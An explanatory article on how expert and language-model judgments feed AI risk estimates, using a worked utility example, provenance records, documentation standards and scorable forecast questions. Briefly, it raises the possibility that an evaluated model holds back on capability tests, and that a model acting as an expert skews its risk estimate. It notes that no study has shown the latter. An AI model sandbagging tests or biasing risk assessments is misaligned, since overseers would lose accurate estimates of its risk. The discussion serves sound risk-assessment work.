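# Recording and scoring expert judgments in AI risk estimates

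## What an AI risk estimate is built from

An AI risk estimate states how likely or how large some harm from artificial intelligence is. It might give the chance that criminals use a language model to shut down a hospital's computers this year, or the yearly cost of such attacks in dollars. AI developers, regulators and independent researchers all produce these estimates, and the law increasingly calls for them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate "systemic" risks by state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods.

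In older fields, risk estimates are based mostly on counts. An actuary, for example, can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe because none has happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses, which might have served as a substitute, are poorly documented. AI risk estimates therefore rely on judgments. A *judgment* is a probability, quantity or verdict that a person (or, lately, a language model playing the expert) supplies to a risk estimate in place of measured data. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining judgments from experts. Most of the judgments below are probabilities, though some critics think probabilities are unsuited to such questions. Verdicts in words also count, such as those in the risk reports that the AI developer Anthropic publishes about its own models.

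Developers test their models, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. Estimating risk from the scores still takes expert judgment. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a score can only be an input to a risk model, because the harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and how they carry out the attack.

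In a small experiment, two groups of cybersecurity experts worked from the same material and reached very different estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked them how likely a crime group would be to succeed with a piece of malware if it had an AI model that could solve a given puzzle from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, but none harder. The experts were told that the chance without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in a study not yet published. For the fourth of five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, and two in the other group both settled on 33%.

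Both groups had the same facts about what the model could do. One thought the model would help crime groups a great deal, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought that real malware work is messy and that success at isolated puzzles reveals little about it. Murray and colleagues also discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The panel was tiny and had fifteen minutes per puzzle, so the size of the split means little. Its cause matters more, because running the model on further puzzles of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

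### One method, step by step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for combining many such judgments into one figure. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a research organisation. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. People make judgments at every step, including some where no one asks an expert for a number.

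The modellers first build scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and then narrow the list. The companion report keeps nine, chosen with the help of four cybersecurity experts, who favoured attacks with a history and dropped unrealistic ones. Murray and colleagues concede that this tilts the selection toward familiar attacks, but defend it because they look only twelve months ahead. That may well be reasonable, but it means that a wholly new kind of attack adds nothing to the total, even though no one had to record an estimate of zero for it.

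Next they break each scenario into risk factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They split the chance of success further into stages, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and collecting files. They take these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. How finely to split is a judgment. Experts find narrow questions easier, but a list of stages will miss some routes that an expert would have implicitly allowed for if asked only whether the attack would succeed. And if experts picture different attacks from one question to the next, the product of their answers may not correspond to any attack they had in mind.

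The third step is to estimate the baseline, the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI. Some data is available from incident reports, police and security firms, but attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. A specialist then reviews the whole baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. They raised the attacker's chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. They raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which he found "a little high". They cut the chance of collecting valuable files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he did not expect this stage to be much of an obstacle.

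The team concludes that the process works as planned. This is a generous reading of a test with one reviewer, who knew beforehand that the scenario might contain false values. The test does support the claim that a specialist can notice when someone has moved a number far from the team's estimate. It doesn't show whether the team's estimates were right, and the original reasons for all three numbers included a warning that the source material was weak. According to the companion report, Murray and colleagues typically accepted a different baseline value when a reviewer proposed one, and they worry that reviewers who see a finished model will drift toward its numbers. A baseline value may therefore reflect the judgments of both the team and a reviewer, each influenced by the other.

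In the fourth step, the modellers pick indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI model that bear on the risk factors. They looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers then paired each risk factor with one of the two benchmarks. Some pairings are weak. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the modellers use skill at hacking puzzles as a proxy for it.

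Only at the fifth step does formal elicitation begin. The modellers ask each expert to imagine an AI model for which a given benchmark task is the hardest it can reliably solve, and to estimate a factor on that assumption. Every estimate takes four answers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies within that range

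The experts answer alone and give written reasons, discuss the results as a group, and then answer again. They don't need to agree. For the companion report, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm.

One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, though this may only be because a probability cannot exceed 1. The results also seem to depend heavily on who supplies the judgments. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and in the one scenario where humans and language models both answered, the humans predicted a much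 larger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times larger.

The last step is aggregation. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's range. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, works out the resulting risk, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. Picking every expert with equal chance amounts to a decision to trust them equally. For an attack that needs *k* stages in a row, the chance of success is the product

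*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the chance of passing a stage given that the attacker has passed the stages before it.

The arithmetic relies on assumptions about which factors depend on each other. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although they acknowledge that more people would presumably try an attack that usually works. Modelling every such link takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked, a model with ten factors has forty-five, and most current models assume independence with little justification. Some errors would also affect all scenarios together. If the benchmark tests understate what an AI model can do, because the testers made too little effort or the model held back, the estimate for every scenario will be too low.

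Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that other experts can say which numbers they reject.

### A worked example: the utility

The published models contain dozens of numbers. An invented case with three is easier to follow. Suppose that someone wants the yearly chance of a serious AI-aided attack on one utility, and reasons like this:

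| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| A capable group tries | 0.4 |
| If it tries, AI help carries it past a step it would otherwise fail | 0.3 |
| If it gets past that step, the utility's defences fail | 0.05 |
| Yearly chance of a serious AI-aided attack (the product) | 0.006, or 0.6% |

If the regulator tolerates at most 1%, the utility passes. Changing the 0.3 to 0.6 raises the product to 1.2%, and the utility fails even though nothing about the utility, the attackers or the AI model has changed. With the other two numbers fixed, the utility fails whenever this number is above 0.5.

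Doubling either of the other factors would have the same effect, but estimators can draw on records of past attempts against utilities for the 0.4 and on security drills for the 0.05. There is the least data for the 0.3, and the two groups in the malware pilot disagreed about this kind of number.

An auditor will want to know which expert gave the figure of 0.3, when they gave it, exactly what question they were answering, and what evidence they used. The auditor will also want to know whether anyone changed the figure afterwards and how the expert's earlier judgments have turned out.

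The date matters because "current AI" in the companion report means the models of October 2025, and an estimate of 0.3 for those models is not an estimate for the models attackers use today. The wording matters because Murray and colleagues found that experts in the pilot were unsure whether the imagined AI model could solve a puzzle once or every time, and answered on different assumptions. Changes matter because they can be large. One expert in the pilot put the chance of success at 75% for the easiest puzzle, then lowered it to 30% after the discussion. In the utility's case, a revision of that size would move the result across the regulator's limit.

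A *provenance record* is the stored account of who gave a judgment, when, in answer to what exact question, on what evidence, and how anyone later changed or used it.

Answering the last question requires known outcomes. *Resolution* means deciding what the true answer to a forecast question was, using criteria fixed in advance. A judge's *track record* is the set of their past judgments that have been resolved and scored. Its two most important qualities are calibration and discrimination, and a judge can have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose ten of a hundred possible events occur. A judge who gave every event 10% is perfectly calibrated but has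 no discrimination. A judge who gave 60% to the ten that occurred and 40% to the other ninety discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

It may never be possible to check the judge's estimate of 0.3 against an outcome. Perhaps no capable group will try, or one will and nobody will be able to establish whether AI made the difference. The judge's track record then has to come from other questions, and someone must decide how well accuracy on those predicts accuracy on this one.

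### What an audit can establish

An auditor who looks into the 0.3 might establish that the record is complete, that the reasoning holds, or that the judge has been accurate. Anyone with access to the files can check completeness right away. Checking the reasoning takes a second expert, who asks whether the evidence supports 0.3 rather than 0.1 or 0.6. Checking accuracy takes outcomes, often years of them. One finding does not establish the others, because a complete record can document a number picked at random, a careful argument can start from a bad statistic, and a forecaster with an excellent track record may have written down only a number.

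Accuracy is the hardest thing to establish about a whole risk model. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants noted that nobody can show a model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the models exist to help prevent those outcomes. They proposed two partial checks, neither of which validates the model's overall estimate. Modellers can vary one input and see how much the result changes, which shows which errors would matter. They can also compare a single factor with an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task when they have AI help.

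Jackson and colleagues call keeping track of a model's assumptions "a more tractable validation problem". They have in mind a system that lists the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them and how much confidence they deserve, so that the model's maintainers can see which assumptions new information threatens. The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough and that new evidence should prompt an update, for example when a much more capable AI model comes out or investigators document a new kind of attack.

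This is expert opinion about where progress is likely, since the workshop did not build or test such a system. It is also not fully independent of the method above, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos are co-authors of both papers. The claim is still plausible, because assumptions can be tracked without a catastrophe to check them against. Beside the utility's 0.3, such a system would list the AI model and the test results that the judge relied on. When a developer released a stronger model, the person in charge of the estimate would know to revisit that number. However, the system would not show whether the judge had already been wrong about the old model.

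## What to record about each judgment

The following is what a complete record could look like for the utility's 0.3, the chance that AI helps a capable group complete a step it would otherwise fail. The utility and the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Expert E4 (name on file) |
| Expertise | Eleven years of responding to break-ins at power and water companies; little experience with AI models |
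| Interests | Works for a firm that sells security services to utilities, though not to this one |
| Question as shown | "Suppose a capable criminal group attacks the utility in 2027 and, without AI, would fail to get from the office network into the control network. What is the probability that help from AI model M gets it across?" |
| Date | First answer 14 October 2026, final answer 21 October 2026 |
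| Evidence supplied | Model M's test results (from its developer), the utility's 2025 security test, summaries of four attacks on other utilities. E4 did not know the regulator's limit. |
| First answer | 0.45 |
| Answer after discussion | 0.30 |
| Range | 0.15 to 0.55, with 80% confidence |
| Rationale | "Groups like this usually stall here because they don't know the equipment. Model M can explain the equipment, but in tests it needed a map of the network. I first assumed the group would have one. Two colleagues said it usually doesn't. I would go above 0.5 for a model that managed without a map." |
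| Facilitator | F2, a consultant with no stake in whether the utility passes |
| Use in the model | Second of three factors, model version 1.2, entered unchanged |

### Why each field is there

Recording the judge's identity links the estimate to their track record, if they have one. Their expertise also belongs in the record because it shows what a panel covers. However, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts. Experts with similar training may agree only because they share assumptions, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned in NUREG-1563, its 1996 guidance on expert elicitation. The NRC also wants experts to disclose conflicts of interest, including ties to an employer, financial or professional gain, and social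 or political causes. It accepts that some experts will have such conflicts and suggests balancing them with other panellists.

The exact question matters because a misreading can look like a disagreement. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the ransomware questions from Murray and colleagues' companion report to two panels, each made up of one language model playing five experts. Both panels' first estimates of the ransom were below the figure for attacks without AI. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if it does, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the two and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz asked explicitly about the amount paid by victims who pay, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median. They found the misreading in the models' written reasoning. Anyone with only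 the numbers would have taken the low estimates as a forecast of smaller ransoms.

The date of a judgment shows roughly what the judge could have known, and a list of the evidence shows this more exactly. When Lorenz and Fritz reran a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, adding observations made after 2018 to the briefing lowered one model's median estimates by 11 to 28%.

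The record should include each expert's answers from before and after discussion, because people do not always write down why they changed them. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts in the ransomware study shifted toward the panel's average after discussion, but did not give the average as a reason. If an analyst keeps only the final answers, nobody can tell whether the panel agreed from the start or converged later. E4's change from 0.45 to 0.30 at least has a stated reason that another specialist can check.

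Ranges are harder to interpret. Hanea and colleagues recommend always asking for them, but they distinguish frequencies from one-off events. An expert can sensibly give a range for the share of similar attacks that would succeed. For a single event, a range around a probability has no clear meaning in standard probability theory. Asking for one may still help by making the expert think about how the best guess could be wrong, but Hanea and colleagues say this idea hasn't been tested enough and advise using only the best guess in later calculations. Murray and colleagues run their simulation on the ranges. The record should therefore state what the range refers to. E4's range makes sense if it refers to the share of such groups that would get across with Model M's help.

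The rationale lets a second expert check the reasoning, but it may explain little of the number. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the written reasons of humans and language models into eleven patterns, such as starting from the baseline or pointing to a technical limit. The patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the answers beyond what the panel and the question explained. Rationales are more useful for exposing misunderstandings, as with the ransom. Asking experts what would change their minds also helps, because the person maintaining the estimate then knows what to watch for, such as the test result in E4's last sentence.

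The facilitator runs the session and can steer it. Hanea and colleagues think facilitators should be neutral about the outcome, but they know of no study of how facilitators influence a group in this setting. Naming the facilitator in the record would let someone study that influence later.

The last field, use in the model, comes from a lesson in estimating earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated these hazards at 69 nuclear reactor sites for the NRC, relying heavily on expert judgment. The power industry made its own estimates for 56 of the sites. The two teams had essentially the same data but got significantly different results, which reviewers attributed mainly to how each team had combined its experts' answers. The NRC now wants analysts to clearly separate what an expert said from what they did with it afterwards, such as smoothing or averaging.

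### Where the fields come from

Most of the fields appear in NUREG-1563, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote for a planned store of highly radioactive waste. The store would have to stay safe for thousands of years. No one could test that directly, so the applicant, the US Department of Energy, would have to rely partly on expert judgment. The NRC set out nine steps, from defining the purpose of the elicitation to documenting it. The documentation should show "what was done, why, and by whom", including each expert's own answers, the logic and information behind them, and the reasons for any revision. The applicant should also explain why it used judgments instead of collecting data. The NRC warns that following all nine steps does not make the conclusions acceptable, though poor documentation will weaken them.

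The NRC's guidelines for earthquake studies have stricter reproducibility requirements. They are called the SSHAC guidelines, after the committee that wrote the first version in 1997. Under the 2018 version, a study team must document its work in enough detail for others to reproduce the analysis and list all the data, models and methods it considered. Independent reviewers follow the project throughout and confirm in a closing letter that the team has documented the basis for its model. The aim is a model that covers the range of technically defensible views, so the record focuses more on the model than on any one expert.

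The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation puts more emphasis on the work done before experts see a question. A working group frames the problem, a steering group chooses the experts and the method, and an elicitation group questions the experts. The record can then show who chose the question. In the utility's case, someone chose to ask about Model M and one particular step, and E4 may have had no say in either choice.

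The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its author teams to write a "traceable account" of each key finding, explaining how they assessed the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. A reader can trace a finding to the literature but not to individual authors, because the team gives one joint judgment. For AI risk, the useful part is the explicit rating of evidence. A developer's own test of its model and an independent experiment might support the same estimate of 0.3, and a list of documents would not show the difference.

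Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring the nuclear approach to AI. For every path from an AI system to a harm, assessors using their workbook must write down:

- the feature of the system that starts the path, and the main steps
- the key assumptions and why they are justified
- the quality and relevance of the evidence
- known uncertainties and possible biases
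- how severe and how likely the harm is
- how much the result depends on the critical assumptions

The workbook also produces a timestamped log of all finished scenarios and a report card with the date, the make-up of the team and the version of the AI system. These requirements cover reasoning well, but the list for each path has no entry for who gave which estimate. When a team still disagrees after discussion, it uses the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk. That rule may be sensible, but later readers need the lower estimates too.

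Assessors choose from nine broad bands of likelihood instead of giving exact probabilities, because Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid false precision. The top band runs from odds of 1:10 to odds of 1:1. The utility's 0.3 and a value of 0.5 would both fall in this band, although 0.5 would bring the utility up to the regulator's limit, so it seems better to record the expert's number alongside the band. The workbook was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so there is no evidence yet on whether such records improve estimates.

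### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. The claim rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he told them, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost a hundred reports based on his account.

An American official who met the defector in 2000 worried about his reliability. In the autumn of 2002, a German official warned a senior Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer that the man might be making things up. The presidential commission that investigated the failure in 2005 found that such doubts circulated inside the CIA but did not reach the estimate's readers. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories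 after the invasion, and in 2011 the defector admitted that he had lied.

A second defector's case shows the failure to track provenance even more clearly. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that he had fabricated information, but nothing linked the notice to the report he had already supplied. Nobody withdrew the report, and analysts used it in the October estimate to support Curveball's story.

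Better records might not have prevented the mistake, because some CIA analysts heard about the doubts and defended the source anyway. But the readers of the estimate never had the chance to disagree with those analysts.

US intelligence agencies have since worked under two directives, both first issued in 2007. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis and includes a scale of probability words. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Directive 206 requires citations and descriptions of sources, including anything that affects their credibility, such as access, motive or possible bias. Both directives focus on the evidence for a judgment, and the nuclear guidance requires more detail about how each expert reached an answer.

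The evidence field should include known doubts about the evidence. If E4 relied on test results from Model M's developer that another laboratory failed to reproduce, that failure should appear next to the results.

### Records that a computer can follow

Connecting a warning by hand to every estimate that depends on it is tedious. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard for describing where data comes from. It has three basic categories. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document, an answer or an estimate. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a discussion or a run of the risk model. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility.

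Standard relations connect them. Part of the utility's record would look like this:

```
entity(ex:answer1, [ex:value="0.45"])
entity(ex:answer2, [ex:value="0.30"])
activity(ex:discussion)
agent(ex:E4)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:answer2, ex:discussion)
wasAttributedTo(ex:answer2, ex:E4)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answer2, ex:answer1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:estimate1, ex:answer2)
```

The last line records that the utility's risk estimate depends on E4's second answer. If a similar line connects that answer to Model M's test results, a program can list every estimate that depends on those results. Someone could have run the same search to find what depended on the fabricating defector's report.

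PROV has no built-in fields for a probability range or a rationale, so an organisation must define its own. The organisation must also get people to enter the links, because the program cannot find a warning that stays in someone's email, just as the readers of the Iraq estimate could not see one.

### Language models as experts

When a language model plays the expert, as in most scenarios of Murray and colleagues' companion report, the record needs some extra fields:

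- the model's exact name and version, its developer, and the company that ran it
- the full prompt, including any expert role the model was told to play
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much answers vary between runs, and the amount of reasoning allowed
- the number of runs and the answer from each
- whether the model could look things up and, if so, what it retrieved and on what date

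*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives most of these details. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models, without web access, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Kauk published the prompt and the raw replies. Only about 54% of the variation among single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was noise from one run to the next. Averaging five runs of the question raised the share to 85%.

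Murray and colleagues also describe their settings. They gave one model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, set the temperature to 1.0 so that the answers would vary, and averaged the results. The choice of model may affect the answers more than the profiles do, which would make the model's name more important to record. Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts had read a summary of each other's arguments, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

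Tests of these simulated experts have had mixed results. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, two leading models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply using the average of the other scores. This advantage largely disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the models were evidently relying on prior information about the systems. This is good evidence that language models have some ability to make estimates, but predicting a benchmark score from a table of similar scores is much easier than predicting whether a criminal group will get into a control network.

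Other tests compare language models with people. On the malware questions that had split two groups of human experts, GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of the more worried group on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 was about 13 points away from it. The two human groups were almost 17 points apart. In the ransomware scenario of the companion report, Murray and colleagues found that language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but the totals were still far apart. Lorenz and Fritz found that models and people differed most on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. Agreement with people is also a limited test of accuracy, since nobody knows which human group was right.

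The models' uncertainty ranges are less reliable than their best guesses. In the benchmark test, the ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts disagreed less and expressed uncertainty less consistently than real ones. For some questions, the simulated experts' answers even implied that risk would fall as the attackers' AI became more capable.

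A more basic objection is that if language models supply the judgments, AI systems are estimating the risk of AI systems, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". Part of the worry is that language models draw on the same human writing and may share its errors. Kauk's results support this. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while that of 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question ranged from 0 to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Estimates of 10% from ten models should therefore count for much less than ten separate opinions.

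A capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answer. None of these studies shows a model doing so. Still, an assessor should treat the possibility as a conflict of interest and record whether the same company developed both the estimating model and the model under assessment. Using models from several developers helps somewhat, but those models were trained on much of the same material. A better check is to have human experts answer a sample of the same questions. Jackson and colleagues also favour combining automated estimates with human oversight, and add that policymakers may distrust an automated estimate even when it is accurate.

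The circularity objection is weaker for some questions than for others. A model's estimate of the average ransom payment can be checked against actual payments. Its estimate of whether people can keep control of models like itself is much harder to check, and for that question the circularity is a serious reason not to rely on it.

### Which judgments deserve a full record

The human experts made as many as 900 estimates for a single scenario in the companion report. An analyst doesn't have to fill in a dozen fields by hand for each one, because most of the values repeat. All nine experts saw the same questions and evidence, and the analyst needs to enter the details of a session only once.

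The bigger burden is the experts' time. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, but they know of no one who has measured how quality falls as the number rises. Writing down reasons takes more time, but perhaps not much more, since the reasons in the ransomware study averaged 234 characters, or about two sentences.

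Varying one input, known as *sensitivity analysis*, can show where more effort would pay. The utility's three factors carry equal weight in the product, so the useful comparison is how far each could plausibly be wrong. Suppose the analyst settles on these ranges and changes one factor at a time:

| Factor | Value used | Plausible range | Resulting yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.45% to 0.75% |
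| AI help carries it past the step | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.30% to 1.10% |
| The defences fail | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.48% to 0.84% |

Only the 0.3 can push the utility over the regulator's 1% limit by itself, so it most needs a full record. The other two factors still matter, because if both are at the top of their ranges, the yearly chance is 1.05%, which is also over the limit. The method can fail if an expert's range is too narrow. If E4 had been overconfident and given an upper value of 0.45, the yearly chance would have stayed below 1%, and the analyst might have decided that the 0.3 didn't need a close look.

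Regulators already put more effort into more important judgments. The NRC suggests considering formal elicitation when data can't reasonably be obtained, when uncertainty is large and affects whether the applicant meets the rules, when more than one theory fits the data, or when someone must judge whether a worst-case assumption is cautious enough. Its earthquake guidelines have four levels of study, with more experts and more interaction at the higher levels, but studies at every level must be documented well enough for others to reproduce them.

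A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every judgment and a full record of those that could change the decision. The short record would contain the judge, the date, the exact question, the answer and how the model uses it. These fields take little time to fill in but are hard to reconstruct later. An analyst can ask an expert for better reasons afterward, but the expert may not remember which version of the question they answered.

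The record should also include decisions not to ask an expert. To save time, Murray and colleagues did not estimate the effect of AI on any probability that was already above 85% without it. This is defensible because raising 0.85 to 1 would increase the final product by less than 18%, and a reader who knows the rule can check that. If modellers drop a scenario at the start, sensitivity analysis cannot show how much it matters, so the record should at least show who dropped it and why.

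## Wording a judgment so that it can be scored later

If E4 had written that AI help was "unlikely" to get a criminal group into the utility's control network, neither outcome could have proved the judgment wrong. Even if a group had got in with AI help, E4 could have replied that unlikely things sometimes happen. A single answer of 0.3 is no easier to refute, but many such answers can be checked together, because about thirty of every hundred events that E4 puts at 0.3 should happen. "Unlikely" doesn't specify how many should happen. "Low risk" is vaguer still, because it can mean a small chance, limited damage or both.

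Some numerical answers are too vague, too. If the lowest option on a survey is "<50%", nobody can tell the people who mean 2% from the people who mean 45%.

### What "unlikely" means

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

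In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed tying five phrases to numbers, with approximate margins in percentage points: "almost certain" 93% (±6), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). He had started with eleven phrases but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and did not want writers to modify it with adjectives like "serious".

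Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and Kent conceded, that many readers will take only a general impression from a phrase, however carefully the writer chose it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

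US agencies eventually adopted a table. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), replaced the 2007 version of Directive 203, and its table has seven bands. The last column below shows what the utility's yearly chance of a serious attack would be if E4 had used each band's phrase instead of 0.3.

| Phrase in Directive 203 | Meaning | Utility's yearly chance |
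|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0.02–0.10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0.10–0.40% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0.40–0.90% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 0.90–1.10% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 1.10–1.60% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 1.60–1.90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 1.90–1.98% |

"Unlikely" would be precise enough here, since every probability in that band keeps the utility under the regulator's 1% limit. "Roughly even chance" would not settle whether the utility meets the limit. The scale also goes no lower than 1%, and many of the risks that regulators care about are smaller. It has no phrase for the utility's 0.6%, and 1.2% would count as "almost no chance" even though it exceeds the limit.

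ODNI also tells analysts not to state a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood refers to the event and confidence to the evidence behind the judgment, and readers could easily confuse the two in a phrase like "high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used a probability scale. The analyst proposes four wider bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. "Possible" would mean 30 to 50%, whereas Kent wanted it to imply no odds. The analyst's argument may be true of any single forecast, but wide bands discard whatever finer skill analysts have, and measuring that skill requires scored numerical forecasts, like those from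 Canadian intelligence.

### The parts of a scorable question

A scorable question specifies an event, a threshold, a deadline, a source for the answer and a person who settles disputes. For example, nobody can score "a 30% chance of meaningful AI help" without a test for "meaningful".

The event needs a definition that two people working separately would apply in the same way. The malware pilot left unclear what it meant for the AI model to solve a puzzle. In their later method, Murray and colleagues specify that the model must solve the puzzle more than nine times out of ten and usually fail at anything harder.

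The most important judgments often lack a clear threshold. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right worry but is too loose to enforce consistently. California's law on advanced AI is more specific, defining a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But a threshold can be unclear even when it includes a figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers for revising forecasts, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Scoring a forecast of that would first require agreement on whether to count hours, tasks or spending, and on what "substantially" means.

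Besides a deadline for the event, the question should specify how long the scorer will wait for reports. A break-in in December 2027 might not become public until the following summer.

The source used to resolve a question can change the answer. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources, and that public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved. If a question about "AI-aided" attacks relied on such a list, it would nearly always resolve to "no".

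A question also needs a rule for missing or contradictory evidence. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems discover information, has a language model resolve questions from news articles, and the model must treat a question as unresolvable if the criteria are ambiguous, the evidence is indirect or conflicting, or nobody reported the data. This prevents guessing, but it could distort a judge's track record. If companies tend to conceal successful attacks, those attacks will be missing from the record, and a judge who underestimated them will look better than they should. Whoever writes the question should therefore specify in advance whether a lack of reports counts as "no" or voids the question, and the scorer should publish the number of void questions.

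### Rewriting the utility's 0.3

A vague version of E4's judgment would be "AI could meaningfully help attackers reach the control network". The question E4 answered was much better, but it still can't be scored, because nobody can observe the same attack both with and without AI.

An exercise comes closer. Suppose the utility builds a replica of its networks and hires professional testers to attack it.

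| Part | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Event | A team of testers gets from the replica's office network into its control network. The team has already failed to do so in five days without AI, and now has five more days with Model M. |
| Threshold | The team changes a setting on a marked controller. Finding the controller is not enough. |
| Deadline | The exercise ends by 30 September 2027. |
| Source | The replica's activity log, which the referee publishes by 31 October 2027 |
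| Disputes | Two outside specialists, named beforehand, decide together, and a third breaks ties. If fewer than ten teams qualify, the question is void. |

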